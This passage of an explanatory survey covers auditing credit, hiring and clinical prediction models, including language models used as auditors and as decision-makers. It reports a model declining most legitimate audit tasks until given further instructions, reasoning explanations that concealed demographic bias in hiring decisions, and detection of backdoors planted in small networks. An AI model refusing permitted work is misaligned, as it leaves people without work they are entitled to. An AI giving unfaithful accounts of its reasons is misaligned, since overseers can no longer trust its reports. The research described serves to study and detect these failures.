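The ratio matters because of the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for hiring. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) quotes it as requiring that the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the rule covered newcomers and loans, this lender would narrowly pass. The rule belongs to guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, and its official status is now in doubt. On 16 October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House for review a final rule that would withdraw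 the interpretive parts of its version, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Liability for unequal effects comes from the Civil Rights Act, so comparing rates would still be useful in court.

A ratio of approval rates can also hide a large difference in refusals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92 and the lender passes easily, but it refuses the second group five times as often.

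Chance differences between samples are a further difficulty. The number of people the auditor needs in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true approval rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 50% and 40%, the sample size is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. For 50% and 45%, it is about 1,560, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

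Detecting a gap between groups is easier than determining whether it exceeds a legal threshold. If the approval rates are 50% and 40% in groups of 385 people each, the 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from about 0.68 to 0.94. The auditor can be fairly sure that newcomers do worse, but not whether the lender meets the four-fifths rule.

### Changing one attribute

A group comparison mixes the effect of time at an address with the effects of other differences between newcomers and settled people, such as income. To isolate the effect of time at the address, the auditor can send each file twice, changing only that entry. The refused applicant scores −0.3 with a short stay and 0.2 with a long one, so changing this entry alone reverses the decision in her case. If the model always returns the same output for the same input, these two queries are enough to prove this, without a larger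 sample.

How often the address decides the outcome again depends on the population. With one missed payment, it decides the outcome for incomes from 1.8 up to 2.3, and with two missed payments, for incomes from 2.6 up to 3.6. A handful of test files could easily miss both ranges.

A broader version of the test changes any small number of inputs and measures how often the decision flips. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) estimates this rate, defining the distance between two files as the number of inputs that differ. Its estimates were better than a random estimator's at every distance tested.

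Some decision models, including language models, can answer the same input differently each time. If such a model approves a file 60% of the time whatever the address, two single queries with different addresses will disagree 48% of the time by chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore collect many answers to the original text and many to a text with one word replaced. They count the replacement as having an effect only if the answers to the two texts differ from each other more than the answers to the original text differ among themselves. In one of their examples, the answer to a request for legal advice depended on the person's name, although the name was irrelevant to the question.

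The test fails when the attribute is not an input. If the lender's form does not ask for ethnic origin, the auditor cannot vary it, though the model may still use the address as a proxy for it. Tan, Caruana and colleagues argue in *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) that removing race from the inputs mainly makes bias harder to find, because it spreads the bias over all the inputs that correlate with race.

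### Scores out of line with the rest of the file

Tan and colleagues look instead for groups whose scores do not fit their other characteristics. Their method, a form of distillation, fits one surrogate to a whole population rather than to altered copies of a single case. It needs no queries, only past files with the decision model's scores and a record of what later happened, such as who defaulted.

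The surrogate is a sum of separate curves, one for each input and optionally some for pairs of inputs, so a person can plot what each contributes. It includes race and sex as inputs even if the decision model does not. If the surrogate needs a term for a given race to reproduce the scores, people of that race are getting scores that the other recorded inputs do not account for.

That alone does not make the scores wrong. To check, the auditor fits another model of the same form to the actual outcomes. If the scores are on an arbitrary scale, the auditor converts them so that both models work in log-odds, then subtracts one set of curves from the other. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the decision model treats a group more harshly or more leniently than the outcomes warrant. Suppose repayment records show that a missed payment at a recent address lowers the log-odds by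 0.9, but the lender's formula lowers them by 1.3. Correcting this would raise the refused applicant's score from −0.3 to 0.1, a probability of about 52%, and the lender would approve her.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method where they could check the answer. One test used a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. The formula put weights of 3, 1 and 1 on three circumstances. From 126,457 records with 40 inputs, the surrogate recovered those weights and gave every other input a weight of zero. The other test used a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 inputs and said the score used eight of them. The surrogate assigned importance to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex.

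They then applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, whose workings they did not know. Previous offences had a similar effect on the score and on the outcomes. But COMPAS rated African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than the outcomes warranted. It also overrated the risk of women and underrated the risk of 18- and 19-year-olds.

These findings deserve less confidence than the two checks. Every surrogate, including the most complex, typically missed the COMPAS score by about 2 points or more on its ten-point scale. Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing inputs. If the decision model used something predictive that is absent from the auditor's data, the surrogate and the outcome model should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and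 close to zero for the other three scores studied. COMPAS therefore probably used information that Tan and colleagues did not have, which could account for some of the apparent effect of race.

The outcomes can also be misleading. Tan and colleagues note that historical discrimination may have biased the reoffending records. A lender's records are incomplete because nobody knows whether the people it refused would have repaid.

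### Searching many subgroups

An auditor who compares whole sets of curves does not have to name the suspect group in advance. The auditor can also search for subgroups directly, by testing every combination of characteristics, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

Rare subgroups are hard to reach by chance. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the population, the probability that n random queries all miss it is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only at n = 299. An auditor learns almost nothing about how the model treats the subgroup from a single member, and collecting 385 members takes about 38,500 random draws. An auditor that already suspects the subgroup can pick its members' files directly, so the extra queries are needed mainly to find problems that nobody expected.

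Suppose the lender's files contain 25 yes/no inputs and the auditor tests every subgroup defined by three of them, such as "recent address, one missed payment, no savings account". There are 2,300 ways to choose three inputs and eight patterns of answers for each choice, which makes 18,400 subgroups. Even if the model treated all of them alike, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 920 false alarms, so the lender could fairly attribute that many suspicious results to chance.

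The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each subgroup's test must then meet a threshold of about 0.0000027, and z₁ rises from 1.96 to 4.69. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% now takes about 1,500 people per group. If the auditor stays with 385, its chance of detecting the difference drops from 80% to about 3%. Finding 1,500 members of a subgroup can require far more files. When each of the three conditions divides the population in half, the subgroup contains one person in eight and the auditor needs 12,000 files. When each condition holds for one person in ten, independently of the others, the auditor needs 1.5 million.

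Less strict procedures limit the share of false alarms among the reported subgroups instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. Another option is to search one set of files freely and then test only the 20 most suspicious subgroups on fresh files. The correction is then for only 20 tests, and about 730 people per group are enough. However, this method misses a real problem if, by chance, the subgroup doesn't look suspicious enough in the first set to be among those 20.

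Ajarra and Basu's auditor helps with such a search by reporting, besides an overall gap, the values of each input at which the gap between groups is widest. For a model trained on the COMPAS data, the gap was larger among non-white people with several previous arrests. A regulator would do well to treat such a finding as a hypothesis to test on fresh files.

### Choosing queries to save on their number

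Companies may charge for queries or limit them, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. Active auditing uses the answers so far to choose the next query.

Suppose a lender decides by income alone, approving everyone above a cut-off that the auditor doesn't know. The auditor sorts the population by income and queries the lender's decision on the person in the middle. If the lender approves, the cut-off must lie in the lower half, and the auditor queries the middle of that half. After seven queries, the decision is still unknown for only one person in 128. If the population consists of two groups of equal size, the auditor can then calculate the difference in their approval rates to within one percentage point. Random sampling would need about 19,200 people per group to reach that precision with 95% confidence.

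Seven queries are enough only because the auditor knows the form of the model. If the lender also counts missed payments, the seven answers may still fit an income cut-off, but the calculated difference could be badly wrong.

Yan and Zhang generalise the procedure. Their auditor starts with a family of possible models, such as all linear ones, and discards those that contradict an answer. At each step it computes the largest and smallest approval gap among the models that remain. If these are close enough, it stops and reports the midpoint. Otherwise it sends the query that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case. They prove that no deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case. Because computing the best query is intractable in general, they also offer a randomised version that needs somewhat more queries.

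*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapted this to language models that score text. Its auditor, BAFA, trains two small language models as surrogates. Both must roughly match the audited model's answers so far, but one maximizes the gap between groups and the other minimizes it. BAFA then queries the audited model on the texts where the surrogates differ most. The gap here is a difference in ranking accuracy, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Measuring it requires the correct label for every text.

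One audited model was a hate-speech classifier. The researchers had deliberately planted a flaw in it by flipping training labels for comments about marginalised groups, which produced a gap of about 0.14. The other was GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that inferred people's occupations from short biographies. The baseline was stratified sampling, which draws at random within each group.

| Audited model | Permitted error | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling |
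|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row is the paper's headline figure, but its baseline is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. On GPT-4.1-mini the savings were smaller, and for the first 100 to 120 queries BAFA did worse than random sampling. The last row is weak evidence of a saving, because the true gap for GPT-4.1-mini was between 0.02 and 0.045, and an auditor that sent no queries and always reported a gap of zero would have stayed within 0.05. BAFA also needs extra computation to retrain its surrogates repeatedly.

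In Ajarra and Basu's method, each query contains one person from every group, and the company returns only the differences between their decisions. Suppose the company approves 50% of settled applicants and 40% of newcomers. If pairs are matched at random, only the settled applicant gets a loan in 30% of pairs, and only the newcomer does in 20%. The average difference is ten percentage points, the same as the gap between the groups' approval rates. The auditor never sees an individual decision, which makes the model harder to copy. On the COMPAS data, with a linear model and two groups, the method had an error of 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's. Both errors are too small to matter to a regulator, so the protection of the model is more useful than the gain in accuracy.

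### How few queries can be enough

Yan and Zhang show when choosing queries can require fewer of them than random sampling. Let ε be the permitted error in the approval gap. Random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², however complex the model is. For a linear model with d inputs that follow a normal distribution in each group, the best possible method needs a number proportional to the smaller of d and 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. With 300 inputs and a permitted error of one percentage point, the best method needs on the order of 300 queries, compared with 10,000 for random sampling. With a permitted error of ten points, 1/ε² is only 100, so random sampling is the better choice.

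More flexible models, which are usually the ones that most need an automated auditor, are harder to audit with few queries. Yan and Zhang measure a family's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of files that models in the family can approve and refuse in every possible combination. When this dimension is much larger than 1/ε², there is always some population and some model for which no method does substantially better than random sampling. This is a worst-case result and concerns approval rates, so it is compatible with BAFA needing fewer queries on particular language models, but it means nobody can promise such a reduction in advance.

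The bounds also assume that the auditor knows the population, that for the active methods the auditor knows a family of models that includes the decision model, and that the company answers truthfully. A real audit may not meet these assumptions. Ajarra and Basu relax the last assumption by repeating each query with similar files and taking the most common answer. In one test, the company could falsify answers with a probability of 40%, and the error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. Their guarantee requires that this probability stay below one half and that similar files mostly get the same true answer.

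### Justification and later updates

Queries alone cannot show whether a difference is justified. Under American employment law, an employer can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity (*Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding*, National Law Review, 2026). The other side can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Settling these points requires evidence beyond the decision model's outputs, about how people perform in the job and what results other selection methods would have produced.

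An audit also covers only the model that answered the queries. In an example from Yan and Zhang, a random sample covers half of a group. The company can then switch to a model that gives the same answers for the sampled half and different ones for everyone else, which changes the approval gap by up to 50 percentage points. They call an audit manipulation-proof if every model in the family that agrees with the recorded answers has nearly the same gap. Such an audit can need far more queries than measuring the gap once. In another of their examples, a small, fixed number of random queries is enough to estimate the gap, but a manipulation-proof audit has to query more than half the group, however large the group is.

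An audit result can go out of date even when the lender is honest, because routine refitting of the model can also change the gap. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the audit, which takes little effort with a script. But repetition brings back the problem of multiple tests. If the lender treats two groups identically and the auditor runs an independent test at the 5% level every month, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 46%.

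## Language models as auditors of prediction models

Unlike a script, a language model can write its own tests of a decision model, so it might find faults that nobody specified. To act as an auditor, it needs a written description of the decision model's inputs and a tool that returns the model's output for any case it sends. The audit then runs roughly like this:

1. The language model reads what each input means, which values it can take and what the decision model predicts.
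2. It writes a short program that invents cases and sends them to the decision model.
3. From the outputs it forms a hypothesis about how the decision model works, then sends cases that could prove the hypothesis wrong.
4. After enough rounds of this, it writes a surrogate for the whole model.
5. It lists the features of the model that look like faults, with the size of each.

For the loan formula, the auditor might invent equal numbers of newcomers and settled applicants, half of each with one missed payment and half with none. If it first fits a surrogate that only adds up separate effects, every prediction will be off by 0.125 in log-odds. Adding a term for newcomers with a missed payment removes the error, and its coefficient is −0.5, as in the lender's formula. A script could do the same calculations, but here the auditor has to choose the invented applicants, the form of the surrogate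 and the suspicious combination itself. It also has to judge whether the combination is a fault, which it can't determine from the outputs, so it must draw on general knowledge about lending.

### Early agents and a conversational explainer

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built *FIND*, a set of more than 2,000 small functions, to test whether a language model could work out what an unknown function does. Some functions were numerical formulas, some rearranged strings of letters, and some returned facts, such as a country's capital, except for countries in one region. An agent based on GPT-4 chose its own inputs, saw the outputs and wrote a description of the function.

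This agent, the best tested, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to find the general rule and miss local exceptions, such as a short interval where the function returned noise. That is a serious weakness in an auditor, because a credit model could work for most people and fail for one group. The agent also searched too narrowly. To find out which concept a function responded to, it tried common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds only to arachnids. When the researchers supplied ten starting words, two of them relevant, its success on such functions rose from 56% to 89%. Llama-2, a weaker model, often made up outputs without running the function.

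In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues moved from toy functions to components of real vision models. Their agent, MAIA, had tools for generating and editing inputs, finding the real examples that most strongly activate a component, and summarising results. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can write free-form code and reuse results from earlier experiments.

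In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022), a person asks questions about a prediction model, and a language model only translates each question into commands from a fixed list, such as "change this input" or "find counterfactuals". A conventional program runs the commands and puts the results into prewritten sentences. The system therefore can't invent a result, but it can mistranslate a question. On 200 questions about a German credit dataset, the best language model produced exactly the right commands 63.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 44.6% on questions that combined commands in ways absent from its training examples.

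In a user study with a diabetes model, 45 healthcare workers correctly answered 91.8% of the questions they completed with TalkToModel, compared with 66.1% with a point-and-click dashboard. They and a small group of machine-learning professionals also took about half as long to answer with TalkToModel. Because explanation methods can disagree, TalkToModel runs Kernel SHAP and four versions of LIME, perturbs the inputs that each ranks highest, and keeps the explanation whose top inputs change the model's output most. Users see only that explanation unless they request a particular method. TalkToModel can answer a question about newcomers with missed payments, but only if the user thinks to ask it.

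### A blinded test with planted flaws

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model can find faults without such help. They used the International Stroke Trial, a public database of 19,435 patients from 36 countries, and trained eight models on the patients who joined the trial earlier. Some models predicted death within six months, and the others predicted death or dependency at six months. The four types of model were logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate curves for inputs and some pairs of inputs. These models estimate risk and don't make decisions themselves, but they have the same form as a credit score, taking 25 facts about a person and producing log-odds.

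Liu and Yang kept the eight clean models and made three flawed copies of each, 24 in all. Each copy had one planted flaw, of one of these kinds:

- **Subgroup:** the model predicts a risk 1.0 too low, in log-odds, for a group such as women with hemianopia (the loss of half the visual field).
- **Reversed direction:** an established risk factor, such as drowsiness, lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it.
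- **Implausible step:** the risk suddenly jumps or drops by 1.0 at an arbitrary point, for example above the age of 78.

A drop of 1.0 turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%, so these are large flaws.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. Its only tool ran code and returned the audited model's predictions. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 calls to the tool, though each call could contain an array of invented patients. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it asked for problems of the three kinds above. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the runs, and a program applied them. They also checked every call record and found no attempt in these runs to look inside the tool instead of querying the model.

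Astra's surrogates were faithful, with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for surrogates that an analyst had fitted. R² measures how much of the variation in the model's log-odds a surrogate reproduces, with 1 meaning all of it. Astra's surrogates were more faithful partly because they were longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with the analyst's 42. No doctor or loan officer could take in 128 terms at a glance. A surrogate with a high R² can also be wrong about individual cases. For the neural networks, Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.941 and were off by 0.27 on average. The refused loan applicant is only 0.3 below the threshold, so an error of that size would be almost large enough to change the surrogate's prediction for her.

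Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. For each model, it found the flaw in either all three runs or none, so the sample is effectively 24 flawed models, of which Astra caught 23 (95% interval 80% to 99%). It listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

The missed flaw was a reversal in the logistic regression for death. Visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in perceiving where things are, raised the log-odds of death by 0.29 on average in the clean model and lowered them by the same amount in the flawed one. This was the smallest of the planted reversals; the others reversed effects of 0.44 to 1.75. Even so, a patient whose other characteristics implied a 21.5% risk of death would get a prediction of about 17% instead of 27%. The flaw moved affected patients' predictions by 0.58 in log-odds, almost twice the distance between the refused loan applicant and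 approval, so an auditor that misses flaws of this size could miss some that decide who gets a loan.

### Comparing the auditor with a script

Liu and Yang wrote a script for the same task, and it found all 24 planted flaws using only queries. It found more than the language model did, but the comparison is uneven. Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of flaw to look for. They also gave the script a list of ten established risk factors, whereas Astra had to supply that knowledge itself. None of the script's 45 reports failed the check described below, but this was almost certain because the script used the same measures as the check.

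Even with these advantages, an earlier version of the script found no planted subgroup in a trial on simulated outcomes before the main test, and Liu and Yang changed its search method. The language model needed no search procedure from them, but its prompt also named the three kinds of problem, so the test does not show what it would find without being told what kinds to look for. A general auditor would be worth having when the kind of fault is unknown, because anyone who knows the kind can write a script to find it.

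### The rest of the problem list

Astra listed 1,132 problems across all 96 runs, far more than the number of planted flaws. This total includes the planted flaws it found. The number of problems depended heavily on the type of model, averaging 1.5 per run for logistic regressions and 22.5 for explainable boosting machines. Astra also listed more problems for clean models than for flawed ones, with averages of 17.3 and 10.0 per run.

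Liu and Yang's program could check 1,089 of the reports against the audited model. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to show a departure of at least 0.25 in the reported direction, and a reported reversal had to appear in the factor's average effect. By this rule, 60% failed, where Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. They then looked at why:

| Kind of report | Checkable | Passed | Failed: real but smaller | Failed: true for some patients | Failed: not found |
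|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described something real. The predictions of gradient-boosted trees and explainable boosting machines change in steps, many of them small. If Astra correctly reported a step of 0.2, the report failed because the step was below 0.25. Another 79 reports were true of at least 5% of patients but not of the average. The remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described effects that the program could not find in the model.

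This makes the 60% figure look less alarming, though Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results. Accuracy is also not enough to satisfy the prompt, which was to list features that a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected. A list of twenty tiny steps is a poor answer even if every step exists.

Reports that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction were the least reliable. Only 22 of 113 passed the check, and at least 21 of those correctly identified planted reversals, so almost every report of an unplanted reversal failed. A lender could reasonably object to an auditor with that record, and a reviewer would have to work through lists of reports that mostly fail the check.

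The order of the list helps only when the audited model has a serious flaw. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs still listed at least one problem. The first item passed the check in six runs, and in eleven the program could not find it in the model. An auditor of an unfamiliar model does not know beforehand whether it has a serious flaw. Liu and Yang suggest having the language model propose problems and a program check each one on the audited model before a person reads it. The check needs only further queries to that model, not data about real outcomes.

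### Unexpected relationships

Liu and Yang also asked Astra to list relationships in the models that a doctor would not expect, because an audit might reveal something true and previously unknown that a model had learned. Astra listed 601 such relationships in the eight clean models. The researchers tested them on patients who had joined the trial later and whom the models had never seen. A relationship held if, after adjustment for the other inputs, it appeared in these patients in the stated direction and was too large to be due to chance.

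Only 68 of the 601 held, or 11%. Random pairs of inputs with random directions held 6% of the time. A conventional regression scan produced 101 candidates, of which 28% held, but its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang first discarded everything that failed the same test on the training data, the two methods were about equal, at 33% for Astra and 30% for the scan. The scan had also found 16 of the 19 distinct relationships from Astra that survived both tests. (Some relationships that failed may still be real but too weak to detect in the later patients.)

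A faithful description of a model therefore includes the noise it learned. This noise matters to a person refused a loan because it affects her score whether or not it reflects anything real about borrowers.

### Calculating instead of reading weights

Earlier the same month, a blog post had reported that Astra could read the raw weights of small neural networks and work out what they did. In a companion study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how much this ability depends on the weights and how much on running calculations. They trained networks on simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and planted known relationships in the data. In some networks, for example, the risk of death rose only when two laboratory values were both high. Astra received either the weights as text and no tools, or a calculator that could run code on the network.

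With the calculator, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one, even networks with 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in the 21 runs on networks without one. In 18 of these 60 runs, the calculator returned only predictions, not weights, and the results were just as good.

Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but it became unreliable at 3,457 weights, where it found the relationship between the two laboratory values in only one of three runs. For networks of that size with nothing planted, the R² of its surrogates ranged from 0.88 down to −0.54. A negative value means that the surrogate did worse than predicting the average output for every patient. Astra could not do enough arithmetic to explore the whole network, so it calculated how the output changed around one typical patient and applied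 those slopes to everyone. The resulting surrogate was correct near that patient but inaccurate across the full range of patients.

Whether Astra would do the tasks also depended on its instructions. With the one-sentence default instruction, "Answer the user's request", it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks. In the audits, it had to find groups whose predicted risk differed from what their other characteristics implied. Astra objected that this difference is undefined until someone chooses a reference for comparison. The objection is correct, and choosing a baseline for an attribution raises the same difficulty. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling Astra to choose the most defensible option, name it and continue, it declined none of 24 tasks. But the auditor now chooses the reference, so anyone who relies on the audit should check which one it chose.

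One network in this study had a flaw that came from bad records, which is closer to how real flaws arise. Liu and Yang simulated a region where deaths among older women farmers often go unrecorded because families take the patients home to die. The network learned to underestimate the risk for this group, about 4% of patients, by 1.60 in log-odds. With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, with almost exactly the right boundaries. It raised one false alarm in six runs on a network without the bias. A script that searched combinations of characteristics also found the group, in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. A benefits office's model could have the same kind of flaw if its fraud records mainly reflect where inspectors looked.

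Astra was worse at repairing the network. Liu and Yang asked it to raise the group's log-odds by 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged, which a network of this kind cannot do exactly. Astra added 0.8 to every patient's score. This minimises the largest error for any one patient, but it leaves half the original bias in place and makes the predictions for all other patients wrong.

### Auditors that see only the weights

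In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic language model, the weights of small networks that screened requests for radiotherapy plans. Claude had no tools. The networks were supposed to send a request that broke any of four written rules to a physicist, and all others to automated planning. The researchers planted flaws through the training data. In some networks, every training request that broke one rule also broke another, so the network never learned to recognise requests that broke only the first.

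Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. It usually repaired the flaw by changing about three of the network's 433 weights and biases. Some repairs used numbers so large that they failed in the low-precision arithmetic common in practice, and the network then sent every request, including the impossible ones, to automated planning.

The language model did much worse with healthy networks than with flawed ones. It cleared two of the five healthy networks without being pressed for an answer, and a third only when told to answer at once, calling that verdict tentative. It raised a false alarm on the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this result more important for clinical use than the detection rate. The result also fits the blinded stroke test, where Astra listed problems for nearly every clean model. So far, language models are better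 at finding a large flaw than at establishing that there is none.

Reading the weights gave Claude little advantage in detecting flaws. When it could send up to 150 test requests and see the scores, it found all five flaws of the main types it was given, in two to three minutes each, and correctly judged the one healthy network. Both approaches found one of three hidden triggers (rare input patterns that make the network misbehave), and testing was faster, so the figures do not support Liu and Yang's description of testing as worse than reading the weights. A program that compared the networks with the written rules separated every flawed network from every healthy one in under a second. A lender rarely has that option, because no rulebook states the correct answer for each applicant.

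Four early networks in the same study had an accidental flaw as well as the planted one. When a request named a missing structure, they sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Claude found the planted flaw in all four networks but never found the accidental one, although it had the written rule.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a small, specialized language model to answer questions about the weights of toy networks with about 2,000 weights each. They trained it on networks with harmless oddities, such as dead or noisy parts, then tested it on networks with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker installs. A network with the standard type of backdoor scored as more suspicious than a clean network 93% of the time. Across four types, including some the researchers designed to escape detection, the figure was 81%. Simple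 statistical detectors did well on some types and no better than chance on others.

At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the specialist also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, inspecting 1,000 networks would produce about nine correct alarms and 198 false ones. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) adds that a trained specialist's success is not evidence that a general-purpose model can read weights. The Claude and Astra results are evidence that one can, but only for small networks.

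### From stroke patients to loan applicants

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a language model audits a credit, hiring or benefits model for known flaws. TalkToModel's German credit questions come close, but they tested whether the system understood the user, not whether it could find a fault. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) includes American mortgage data, but its language models are the classifiers being audited. The case for using language models to audit loan or job decisions therefore rests on medical examples.

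Some of the conditions that made the medical tests work may be missing elsewhere. In the stroke test, Astra saw exact log-odds for as many invented patients as its code could process in one minute, and it got a full minute on each call. A lender may return only "approve" or "refuse" and charge for each query. The stroke models had 25 inputs, while a credit model can have hundreds. Most of the planted flaws were large, with sharp edges, because Liu and Yang added them to the output of a finished model. The flaw from unrecorded deaths is an exception, but it comes from a single network and simulated patients.

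The stroke database is also public and well studied, so Astra may have seen its results in training. It could not have learned where the flaws were this way, because a program chose them at random. But knowing what a normal stroke model looks like makes an abnormal one easier to recognise, and Astra would not have that advantage with a lender's private data. Liu and Yang think the familiarity matters more for the unexpected relationships, because Astra could have been recalling findings about the trial.

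Liu and Yang's two studies and Nusrat and Nusrat's study are all preprints from November 2026. Together they cover one real dataset and two kinds of simulated task. Liu and Yang recorded their plans in a private repository instead of a public registry. Nusrat and Nusrat did not preregister their study, and they chose some comparisons after they knew the types of flaw. They also used Anthropic's Claude both as the auditor and as a tool for writing the analysis code. The researchers have released the models, replies and code for all three studies, so others can check the results.

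In medicine, an auditor can also compare a model with medical knowledge. Doctors agree that drowsiness after a stroke is a bad sign, so a model is wrong if it treats drowsiness as lowering the risk. In lending, most people would agree that a missed payment should count against an applicant, but deciding whether it should count more if she moved house last year involves policy and law as well as prediction. A language model can find that interaction in the lender's formula and measure its effect, but someone else has to decide whether it belongs there.

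## When the decision-maker is itself a language model

Suppose the lender drops its formula and has a language model read each application and answer "approve" or "refuse". The applicant now writes a letter that mentions her income, her missed payment and her recent move. An auditor could previously switch one entry from 1 to 0, but now it has to rewrite the letter to say she has lived at her address for three years, and keep everything else the same, including the tone. The letter also contains information the old form didn't collect, such as her name, her grammar and the college she attended, and the model may use any of it. The model's internals are harder to read too, because the formula had a number for missed payments, whereas a language model turns each word into thousands of unnamed numbers, called activations.

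A language model that makes decisions looks easier to explain in one respect, because it can write out its reasons. If those reasons were faithful, nobody would need a separate explainer.

### The model's own reasons

Many language models reason step by step in writing before they answer (a "chain of thought"). *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) says such an explanation can be incomplete, leaving out a factor that influenced the answer, or unsound, citing a factor that did not. Researchers test for these failures by adding a factor to the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions the added factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. If the model approves the applicant's letter without the sentence about her move, refuses it with that sentence, and gives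 only her income as the reason, the explanation is incomplete.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran such a test on hiring. They gave language models real résumés, varied the names to signal race and gender, and told the models in every prompt not to discriminate. When the prompts gave little context, this instruction kept interview rates nearly equal. When the researchers added details of a real employer, such as Meta's description of its company culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. Having the models reason before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, by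 up to 12 points.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés the decision changed with the demographic signal, but none of the 126 explanations acknowledged this, so a human reviewer could have read them all without finding the bias. A few of those changes may have been chance, since a language model can answer the same file differently twice, but chance alone would not produce such a large gap in selection rates.

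Most other measurements use exam questions, with a hint as the added factor. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 openly available reasoning models, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rates are higher than in the hiring test, perhaps because a hint in an exam question is more conspicuous than a name at the top of a résumé. They also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

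The text that reaches an applicant may be less complete than what the model wrote while reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared models' reasoning with their final answers in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. The hint came up in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in another 11.8%, so about two thirds of the final answers left it out. A lender that stores the reasoning has a better record than one that stores only the applicant's letter. But the study counted keywords, and a model can repeat a hint without acknowledging that it relied on it.

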